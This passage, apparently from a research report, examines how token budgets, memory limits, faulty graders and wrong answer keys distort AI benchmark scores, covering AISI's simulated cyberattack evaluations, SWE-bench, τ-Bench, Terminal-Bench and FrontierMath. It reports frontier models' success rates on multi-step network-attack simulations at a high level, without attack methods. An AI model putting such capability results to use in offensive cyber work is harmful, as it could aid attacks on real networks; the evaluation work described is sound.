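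Apple's original results for 13 or more disks and for six or more pairs are therefore not evidence about the models' abilities, but the failures at eight disks were real. Lawsen's success with programs doesn't contradict those failures, because a model can know a method without being able to carry it out by hand for 255 moves. Shojaee and colleagues defend their ban on code by comparing it to a maths exam in which students must integrate by hand. They add that the models had probably seen standard programs for these puzzles in training. The ban is reasonable in a test of working by hand, but trouble following a long procedure by hand is a much narrower failing than a fundamental barrier to reasoning. All the models in this dispute are now obsolete.

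### Token budgets in simulated cyberattacks

Agents usually need many more tokens than puzzle solvers, because the total includes everything they read as well as everything they write. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, worked with the security company Irregular to study how success at hacking depends on the token budget. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes the experiments. AISI let agents use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on capture-the-flag tasks, and its scaffold condensed older material so that a run could continue beyond the model's context window.

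As with Greenblatt's programs for the ARC puzzles, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did.

AISI's longest tests simulate whole attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, each of which could use up to 100 million tokens. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

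AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI had allowed GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 10 million, and with that limit Mythos Preview would also have seemed unable to finish. The comparison is unusually clean because testers can measure an agent's progress at 10 million and 100 million tokens in the same run.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's two simulated attacks in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The later Mythos also became the first model to complete the other simulated attack. Neither simulated network has active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty, so these results don't show that the models could break into a well-defended company.

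AISI estimates, based on hacking and programming tasks that agents had solved, that a task needs about five to ten times as many tokens when it takes a person ten times as long. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that distinguish the newest models from their predecessors.

The token budget affects estimates of how fast AI is advancing. Like METR, AISI estimates time horizons, but for hacking tasks and at a success rate of 80%. For the strongest models, the horizon is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The second figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task takes 12 hours. Among models released over the preceding year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

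### Benchmarks that gain little

Larger budgets don't help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They compared the scores at the budget that testers typically allow with the scores at a larger one:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
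|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

On HealthBench, even a budget 600 times as large made almost no difference. The gains on the two programming benchmarks are small partly because of the starting budget chosen. Typical budgets for Terminal-Bench range from about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens, and the table uses the upper end. A tester who used the lower end would miss much more of a model's capability. The FrontierMath gain of 11.7 points was measured on only 12 problems, so it amounts to between one and two problems per model.

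Part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam may come from guessing. Agents could submit up to 999 answers per run, and a run counted as a success if any answer was right. In half the runs, the harness also reported whether each answer was correct. The gain from the larger budget was 15.5 points in those runs and 8.3 in the others. Someone with a new question has no such feedback and has to choose one answer. McFadyen and colleagues found that counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most of the benchmarks. These concerns apply less to hacking tasks, where finding the flag confirms success.

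Extra tokens may also eventually stop helping on the long hacking tasks. AISI first reported that Mythos Preview's progress on The Last Ones was still rising at 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues, using data from the later version, found that it had plateaued by then, although at a high level. Claude Sonnet 4.5's progress had also plateaued, apparently because the model could get no further.

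### Memory and processor limits

An agent that runs programs also needs memory and processing power. Epoch AI describes a Terminal-Bench task as an instruction, a test script and a container, which is a sealed-off environment where the agent works. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026), the company's own system enforced these amounts as hard limits and shut down any container that exceeded them, even briefly. The official leaderboard enforced them less strictly, and Anthropic investigated when its scores didn't match the leaderboard's.

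Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six settings, ranging from strict limits to no limits. Tripling the strict limits cut the share of tasks lost to infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% but didn't measurably raise the score, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway.

Removing the limits entirely cut these errors by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4 points. More than 2 of those points must therefore have come from runs that had not crashed under the tighter limits. With more memory, agents could use methods that the limits had prevented, such as installing large packages or running demanding tests. On one statistics task, some models start by installing Python's usual data-science packages, which uses up a tight memory allowance before they have written any code. Other models program the mathematics from scratch and need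 much less memory.

The score was 6 points higher with no limits than under the strictest setting. Anthropic suggests being sceptical of leaderboard leads of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. Hardware was probably a smaller problem for Terminal-Bench 2.0 than its defective tasks. Buchanan, Linderman and Re counted 28 of these among its 89 tasks in *Benchmarks as Software*.

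The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that single runs on SWE-bench Verified can differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points even when the setup is unchanged. A tester who ran the benchmark once with each memory setting could easily miss the effect or conclude that more memory lowers the score.

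Terminal-Bench has since adopted Anthropic's method for setting limits. In version 4.0, every task has a time limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely reach. Claude Sonnet 5 still ran out of time on some tasks and also exceeded the maximum length for a single output. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the whole benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers had not switched on a setting that allows outputs of up to 128,000 tokens, so Sonnet 5's score may still be too low.

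### Failed tool calls and timeouts

Kapoor and colleagues used AI to search 1,634 run logs from three benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard for problems. On CORE-Bench and the scientific programming benchmark SciCode, almost every run included at least one failed tool call, even when the agent solved the task. In roughly 40% of failed tasks across the three benchmarks, the agent had run into an obstacle in its environment, such as a crashed browser, a missing file or an unavailable software package.

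Some of these failures come from the model, such as when it writes a command in the wrong form. It would probably make the same mistake in real use, so the low score is fair. Other failures have nothing to do with the model. For example, several scaffolds broke when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini because OpenAI stopped accepting a setting that they sent with every request.

Nobody reran the failed tasks without the obstacles, so the 40% is not an estimate of how many the agents could have solved. The agents might have failed many of them anyway, as with most of the crashed runs in Anthropic's experiment. Agents that recovered from an error partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed as those that didn't, which suggests that the errors prevent some successes. But recovery may just be more common on easier tasks.

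Time limits can exaggerate small differences between agents. Kirgis and colleagues point out that when timeouts interrupt many runs, a slightly more efficient agent can score much higher because it finishes just before the deadline.

### Limits that belong in the test

Whether a limit is a fault depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a token budget that stops an agent in the middle of a cyberattack. The budget makes the result wrong if the benchmark is meant to measure the agent's general ability to carry out attacks, but not if it is meant to measure one combination of model, scaffold and budget. In the second case, the result may still not apply to an attacker with a larger token budget.

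AISI keeps a budget of 2.5 million tokens for its main series of hacking results so it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, the newest models succeed on these tasks so often that AISI couldn't calculate how long a task they can handle. AISI warns that results under this limit understate what the models can do. A tight budget is legitimate for comparing models, but the measured rate of progress applies only to that budget.

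A budget can also represent what a user can afford. McFadyen and colleagues note that scores at low budgets are useful for judging what attackers with few resources could do. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an attempt costs $10 and one in four works, each success costs $40. As the budget per attempt grows, the cost per success first falls because more attempts succeed, then rises because most of the attempts still running are stuck.

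The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for estimating what an attack would cost. It is too low for finding out what a model can do, because a determined attacker may be willing to pay more. Most attackers could also afford more than a very tight budget allows. With AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost about $10, and every attempt cost less than $60.

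## Agent tasks that reject correct work

Even an agent with plenty of tokens, time and memory fails a task if the grader rejects correct work. The instructions may omit something the grader checks, or the grader may accept only the solution its author expected, as when CORE-Bench's grader rejected correctly rounded numbers. Records in a task's database may contradict one another. A task can also break after release if a website or software package it depends on changes. Audits since 2024 have found such faults in several leading agent benchmarks, affecting between a sixth and two-thirds of the tasks. Average scores on two of these benchmarks doubled after auditors removed the suspect tasks.

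### The hidden tests in SWE-bench

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the agent receives a bug report that the project's developers have since resolved, along with the code as it stood before their fix. When the agent finishes, the grader runs two groups of tests that the agent never sees. Tests in the first group failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, so they should show whether the bug is gone. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the fix, so a failure there means the agent broke something else.

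The tests in SWE-bench were written by each project's developers to check their own fix, often after a long discussion that the bug report doesn't include. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function ignored one of its settings and asked whether they were missing something. The developers decided to remove the setting in a later version, and their test requires the function to show a warning with exact wording, including the number of that version. To pass, an agent would have to guess that the developers wanted a warning instead of a working setting, and then guess the warning word for word.

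OpenAI was using SWE-bench to judge how much its models could do autonomously, a risk it tracks before releases, so a score that was too low could have hidden a dangerous ability. It had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers rating each task on how vague the bug report was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid fix. If any of the three saw a serious problem, OpenAI dropped the task. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague reports and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the screening removed 68.3% in all. OpenAI selected 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. With the best open-source scaffold, GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new benchmark, up from 16% on the original.

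OpenAI admits that the screening was probably too strict, and the scores support this. If every removed task had been impossible, all of GPT-4o's successes would have come from the 31.7% of tasks that were kept, and it would have scored about 50% on those. It actually scored 33.2%, which implies that it also solved roughly 8% of the removed tasks.

### Fairer tasks or easier ones

Removing tasks can also raise a score by leaving an easier set. OpenAI's reviewers estimated how long each fix would take an experienced developer if the task had no faults. They estimated that 77.8% of tasks in the original sample would take less than an hour, compared with 91% in SWE-bench Verified.

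The shift towards tasks of under an hour accounts for at most 2.7 points of the 17.2-point increase. If GPT-4o had solved none of the longer tasks, its 16% score would mean that it solved 20.6% of the shorter ones. At that rate, it would have scored 18.7% on the new mix. This calculation leaves out any shift within the shorter tasks, from fixes that take half an hour towards fixes that take ten minutes.

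OpenAI accounted for this by comparing scores within each band of difficulty, averaged over several scaffolds. Scores rose within the bands, most clearly in the two easiest, which contain most of the tasks. A larger share of easy tasks alone would have left the score within each band unchanged, as happened on SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset that was easier by design. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from fairer tasks.

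Working out what a user means is part of a programmer's job, but a programmer can ask the user or discuss the problem with colleagues. An agent on SWE-bench could do neither, so a vague bug report was not a fair test of that skill. Even a highly skilled agent could not have worked out the wording of scikit-learn's warning.

### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro in 2026

By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in about 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

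In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected valid fixes that differed from the developers' own. For example, the tests for a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, load a function called `get_annotation`. The bug report never mentions that name, so an agent that fixes the bug with a differently named function fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. The developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three reported bugs with one change. The task based on that change describes only one of the bugs, but its tests check all three, and models often fixed that one but failed on the other two. Another 5.1% of tasks had other faults.

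The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, so at least that share is flawed, but OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Epoch AI had earlier been confident that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed, mainly because three reviewers had approved each one, but the reviewers evidently missed many flaws.

Subtracting the 82 tasks from the total would not give a reliable corrected score, because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django. OpenAI found that models from Anthropic and Google could also reproduce details of some of the original fixes.

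Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 82 of which are faulty. If none of the 400 are faulty, it has solved 400 of the 418 sound tasks, or 96%. If 31 are faulty, it has solved 369 of the 418, or 88%, and memory may have helped it with some of those too. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation later in the year. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, put the number at 249.

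Models must be able to pass some of these broken tasks, because the best models had by then scored 80.3%. Some tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes, which inflates the score. Others may have an unstated requirement that a model can guess. The share of broken tasks in a benchmark is therefore a poor measure of how many points a model has lost.

### Airline tasks with faulty answer keys

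In τ-Bench Airline, one language model plays a customer, and the agent has to help that customer by looking up and changing bookings in a database, while following the airline's written policy. An answer key lists the correct actions. Kirgis and colleagues, whose finding of faults in 25 of the 50 tasks came up earlier as an example, traced the faults to three causes:

| Cause | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
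| Answer key contradicts the policy | 9 | The key requires a cancellation that the policy forbids |
| Ambiguous instructions to the simulated customer | 8 | The instructions refer to a "wasted" certificate without defining it |
| Database or grading error | 8 | The tool for upgrading a cabin changes the price but not the cabin |

Excluding these tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. Excluding the 25 lowest-scoring tasks instead would have raised it by about the same amount, since dropping half of the tasks can at most double an average. The increase alone is therefore not evidence that the tasks were faulty, and the case for underestimated capability depends on whether the faults are real.

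Kirgis and colleagues first looked for tasks that agents solved less than 5% of the time, which would also pick out tasks that are sound but hard. They also looked for tasks that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones, which is a better sign of a fault. If the answer key requires a cancellation that the policy forbids, an agent that reads the policy carefully will fail where a careless one may pass. According to the paper's main text, the AI judges didn't know the official result, but its appendix includes an instruction for them to set aside any run not marked as a failure. Judges who followed that instruction would have missed faults that helped an agent pass.

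A separate audit supports most of the list. Amazon's *SABER* (2025) had already reported contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks, and retail tasks in which the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has several on file. Kirgis and colleagues discovered this work only after finishing their own. Amazon flagged 24 airline tasks, 20 of which were also on Kirgis and colleagues' list. Dropping only those 20 leaves 30 tasks, made up of the 25 sound ones and five that Amazon did not flag. Successes on the sound tasks amount to 10.0 tasks. The other five add at most 0.4, since the total for all 50 was 10.4. The average pass^5 would then be between 33% and 35%. By this stricter standard the original score was still a serious underestimate, but the correction is about a third smaller.

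Reviewers can disagree about what counts as a fault. Using the same written rules, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33. The researchers considered about a third of the tasks GPT-5 flagged, and a quarter of those Sonnet flagged, to be sound.

Pass^5 is also especially sensitive to ambiguous tasks. An agent may pass such a task when the simulated customer happens to lead it to the expected answer, but this is unlikely to happen five times in a row. A Princeton leaderboard, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists 24 of the 50 tasks as having known issues, which leaves 26 with none listed. Its most accurate agent averages 58.8% on the full set, or more than 29 tasks, so it must sometimes pass faulty ones. The doubling of pass^5 therefore probably overstates how much the faults reduced success on single attempts.

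Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues created the benchmark, has since incorporated corrections from Amazon, Anthropic and others into a new version, τ³-Bench. According to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), the new version changes 29 of the 50 airline tasks. Some of the repairs are superficial. Two tasks depend on the same ambiguous policy clause, but in τ³-Bench the agent may use a workaround in one and must refuse in the other. Sierra changed the simulated customer's instructions in both tasks but didn't change the clause, which could cause the same problem in future tasks.

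### Repairing Terminal-Bench instead of dropping tasks

Auditors can avoid much of the selection problem by repairing faulty tasks and running the agents again. Buchanan and colleagues did this with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. People and AI systems had reviewed the tasks and looked for ways to cheat before release, but within months users had filed more than 50 defect reports.

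In their procedure, one AI agent collects the task's files, old run logs and user complaints. A second classifies the fault and drafts a repair, and a third challenges the diagnosis and reruns the reference solution. The benchmark's maintainers then decide what to change. Human review was necessary because the AI's judgements matched the final list only moderately well. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged 35 tasks, 20 of which were on the final list, and missed eight others that were on the list.

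The final list had 28 tasks. In 16 of them the instructions and the tests disagreed, 12 had broken because of outside changes, and 8 had problems with the computing environment, such as too little memory. (Some had more than one fault.) Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on the old and repaired versions. These are the five tasks with the largest gains and the one with the largest loss, averaged over the agents:

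| Task | Parts repaired | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | Tests | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | Instructions, environment, tests and limits | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| polyglot-rust-c | Tests | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| sam-cell-seg | Instructions and tests | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | Instructions and memory | 15.0% | 66.7% |
| overfull-hbox | Reference solution | 53.3% | 36.7% |

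On the first five tasks, the old tests had often rejected valid solutions. On the last task, a broken setup had led the grader to accept wrong outputs. Success rates fell on ten of the 28 tasks, though some of the smaller changes may be random variation between runs. Overall, the changes to the 28 tasks raised the average agent's score on the whole benchmark by about four points. Individual agents gained up to 12 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Code rose three places in the ranking.

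How an auditor repairs a task affects whether the retest is fair. The Chinese company Z.ai had earlier released a corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0. When a task's instructions didn't match its tests, Z.ai usually told the agent what the tests would check. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, because telling the agent what the tests check can give away part of the answer. Z.ai also corrected the computing environments, for instance by installing a missing utility that Claude Code crashed without. It reports that these corrections alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

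Even the repaired benchmark may underestimate slower agents. More than half of the failed runs timed out. At the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's own scaffold. Most of that gap disappeared when the limits were 32 times as long.

### Tasks that no agent has passed

Benchmark designers value tasks that no agent can solve because they leave room for progress, but a task with no successes may be broken. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) examined development records for Terminal-Bench 3 in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* Of 639 tasks that agents had tried, 125 had no honest success.

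The reference solution failed for 14 of these tasks. In another 8, infrastructure problems caused at least half of the failures. Agents could pass another four only by cheating, and for 21 there was too little evidence that anyone could solve them. The remaining 78 had a working reference solution and no sign of the other problems. In the task pipeline-tied-weights, infrastructure failures ended all 18 attempts before the agent had done any real work, so its 0% pass rate is not evidence about the agents. Agents also failed all 33 attempts at iron-codex, but its reference solution passed, so that 0% is evidence about their ability.

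Even the 78 are only candidates. For 53 of them, the developers had run the reference solution just once. A passing reference solution also doesn't prove that the grader accepts other correct solutions. For example, the reference solution for the scikit-learn task in SWE-bench is the scikit-learn developers' own fix, with their warning text, and it passes.

### Rejected work on websites and desktops

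Computer-use agents operate websites and desktop programs much as a person would, by clicking and typing. Their graders usually check an answer, a web address or the final state of the machine, and can miss a correct result that the agent reached in an unexpected way. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 published runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They concluded that 23 of these marks, or 15.3%, were wrong:

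| Benchmark | Failures examined | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena (simulated websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench (open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 |

In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the grader marked the answer wrong. An OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery information. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for a restaurant got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from another.

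Two AI models judged all 150 runs from screenshots and logs. Two groups of people then independently judged the 74 runs on which the models had disagreed and 30 others. On these 104 runs, the share wrongly marked as failures ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% across the four sets of judgements, so the 15.3% is a rough estimate. Without screenshots, one AI judge found 8 cases of rejected correct work instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

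The audit measured grading errors as a share of failed runs, which differs from their effect on an agent's score. If an agent scores 40% and the grader wrongly rejected 10.7% of its failed runs, correcting those errors raises its score by about six points. Dong and colleagues did not check successful runs, so the net correction could be smaller if some of those were wrongly accepted.

In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on 165 web tasks with four setups, and people reviewed every run that the grader had failed. A reviewer could change a failure to a success only if the records showed that the agent had met the requirements. The agent's own claim to have finished did not count. The corrections added 9 to 14 successes per setup, and the best score rose from 51 tasks (30.9%) to 63 (38.2%).

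The corrections also nearly eliminated an apparent drop in performance when the agent was allowed more steps. With the same memory aid, GPT-5.5 had officially solved 49 tasks with a limit of 15 steps but only 43 with a limit of 25. After the review, the totals were 58 and 57. Gan and colleagues reviewed only failures, so their corrections could only raise the scores. Most of the failures were real, though. In the best setup, 102 tasks remained unsolved, often because the agent had scrolled back and forth without making progress or had answered too early.

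### Why the faults appear late and cost strong agents most

As with CORE-Bench, broken tasks are hard to notice while agents are weak, and a short calculation shows how much difference ability makes. If a fraction u of the tasks is unpassable and an agent solves a fraction a of the rest, the unpassable tasks make up this share of its failures:

u / (u + (1 − u)(1 − a))

At least 16.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are faulty. If we assume for simplicity that the share is exactly 16.4% and that no agent can pass these tasks, they cause about 20% of all failures for an agent that solves 20% of the sound tasks, and about 80% for an agent that solves 95% of them. An auditor who reads ten failures at random would expect to find about two faulty tasks with the weaker agent and eight with the stronger one.

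Stronger agents should also lose more points to faulty tasks, as calculated earlier. On Terminal-Bench, 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, and the two weakest agents scored lower after the repairs. Across all 19 agents, the gain from the repairs grew only slightly with ability. The line Buchanan and colleagues fitted to the results predicts a gain of 3.7 points for an agent that had scored 40% and 5.3 points for one that had scored 80%.

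As agents improve, they find more valid solutions that the task's author didn't foresee, so a test written around one solution can reject more correct work. But OpenAI points out that better models also make audits easier, because they can inspect tests, attempted fixes and logs from runs at a scale that used to be impractical.

Newer benchmarks still have faulty graders, but many of the known faults now favour the agent. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit that counted a suspected fault only if the official grader wrongly marked an answer made to test for it. The audit found that graders accepted corrupted outputs for 6 of 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, the graders for 27 of 82 tasks either accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. One of these graders gives zero to standard commands for SLURM, a widely used job scheduler for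 computing clusters.

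## Wrong reference answers in mathematics and expert-question tests

Tests of mathematics and expert knowledge are usually graded by comparing the model's final answer with a reference answer, so if the reference answer is wrong, every correct response counts as a failure. In June 2026, Epoch AI reported finding errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the main part of the original benchmark and 82% on the corrected version.

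### The highest possible score

If 42% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every problem correctly scores 58%. As with broken agent tasks, stronger models lose more. A model that can solve 10% of the problems loses about four percentage points, and one that can solve 80% loses almost 34.

The errors therefore mattered little when FrontierMath was new. According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), all six models tested in November 2024 solved less than 2% of the problems. With a perfect answer key they might have solved 3%, which would have led to the same conclusion. By early 2026 the best scores were around 50%, which was close to the highest score any model could have achieved given the errors, even though it looked like only half of what was possible.

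A wrong answer key can also give a model a point that a flawless model would miss, if the model makes the same mistake as the question's author. This can easily happen on a multiple-choice test, which offers only a few wrong answers, but it should be rare on FrontierMath, where the answers are mostly large numbers or complicated mathematical objects.

### The audit of FrontierMath

FrontierMath originally had 350 problems. The 300 in Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and the 50 in Tier 4 are at research level. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Models can run Python code while they work, and they submit a short program that returns the exact answer.

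Mathematicians had reviewed every FrontierMath problem before release. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% were faulty, and its second review of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20. Reviewers could easily miss mistakes because checking an answer properly can take nearly as long as solving the problem. The commentator abvx, in *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, describes the errors as mostly lost signs, off-by-one counts, and correct solutions copied wrongly into the checking code. Since the grader accepts only the exact answer, any of these errors causes it to mark a correct answer wrong.

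In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid but waited for people to check them before publishing new scores. Epoch AI published the results a month later in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). It had corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4, for a total of 147 of 350 problems, or 42%. This was more than the AI-assisted review had flagged in May, so the human review must have done more than reject false flags. Epoch AI did not say how many flags the reviewers rejected.

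Some corrections require running models again. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two repairs from January 2026. In one problem, only the grader was wrong, so Epoch AI could regrade old answers, and it found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had been right. In the other, the problem statement was wrong. Epoch AI gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. In a third problem, from the public set, several models had correctly answered the question as printed, but its author had meant to ask a different one.

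### The same model on both versions

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives GPT-5.4 Pro's original scores as 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% on Tier 4. Doroshenko lists 82.5% and 58.5% for the corrected version.

The errors alone could explain these gains. In Tiers 1 to 3, 172 of the 300 original problems (57.3%) were sound. If GPT-5.4 Pro could solve 82.5% of those and failed all the faulty ones, its original score would have been 0.573 × 0.825, or 47%. The actual score was 50%. In Tier 4, where 62% of the problems were sound, the same calculation gives 36%, and the actual score was 38%.

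This calculation assumes that the repaired problems are about as hard as the others, that no model could pass a faulty problem, and that nothing else about the test changed. It also assumes that the private problems used for scoring, which exclude 12 public ones, have the same error rate as the full set. Probably none of these assumptions is exactly right, but the predictions are within three points of the real scores. That difference is about the margin of error for Tiers 1 to 3 and well within it for Tier 4.

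OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems and solutions, which is a reason to be suspicious of OpenAI models' scores. On the original Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4, it solved 55% of the problems OpenAI had never seen and 25% of the others. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant.

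The faulty problems had probably also misled Epoch AI about the limits of earlier models. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that the models of the time could solve at most 70% of the benchmark, even with many attempts. They had solved 57% of the problems at least once. The audit later found that only 58% of the problems had been sound, so the models may already have solved nearly every solvable problem, rather than finding the rest too hard. Some of the problems they solved may have had harmless errors, in which case they left more sound problems unsolved than these figures suggest.

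Comparing scores across the original and corrected versions of the benchmark would overstate progress. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1 to 3. The gap between it and GPT-5.4 Pro is less than five points on the same version, but comparing the 87% with GPT-5.4 Pro's original 50% would suggest a gain of 37 points in a few months.

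### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 expert-level questions from mathematics, the sciences, engineering and the humanities. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, then checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified* (2026).

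Outside specialists first judged each question, its reference answer and its explanation. Several AI models also tried each question eight times, to show where they disagreed with the reference answer. Alibaba's experts then weighed both kinds of evidence and approved 668 questions without changes. For questions that seemed repairable, two independent teams of specialists and AI models proposed corrections, and Alibaba's experts chose among or combined them. This produced 1,143 repaired questions, and the experts could not settle the remaining 689.

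These are the scores before and after for the seven models with published figures, averaged over five attempts at each text-only question. The last two columns cover only questions where the reviewers had corrected the wording or the answer:

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Faulty questions, original | Faulty questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
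| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Zhai and colleagues summarise the gains as 7 to 10 points on the whole exam and 30 to 40 on the faulty questions.

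The 1,143 repaired questions are 46% of the exam, but some repairs changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores. The table gives a better estimate of how many questions had faults that affected scores. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the faulty questions and 9.95 points overall. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the faulty ones make up 9.95/38.0 of the text-only exam, or about 26%. The figures for four of the other models also give 26%.

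Unlike the faulty FrontierMath problems, many of these questions were still possible to pass. Models had scored 8% to 20% on these questions, either because the fault was minor or because they gave the same wrong answer as the key.

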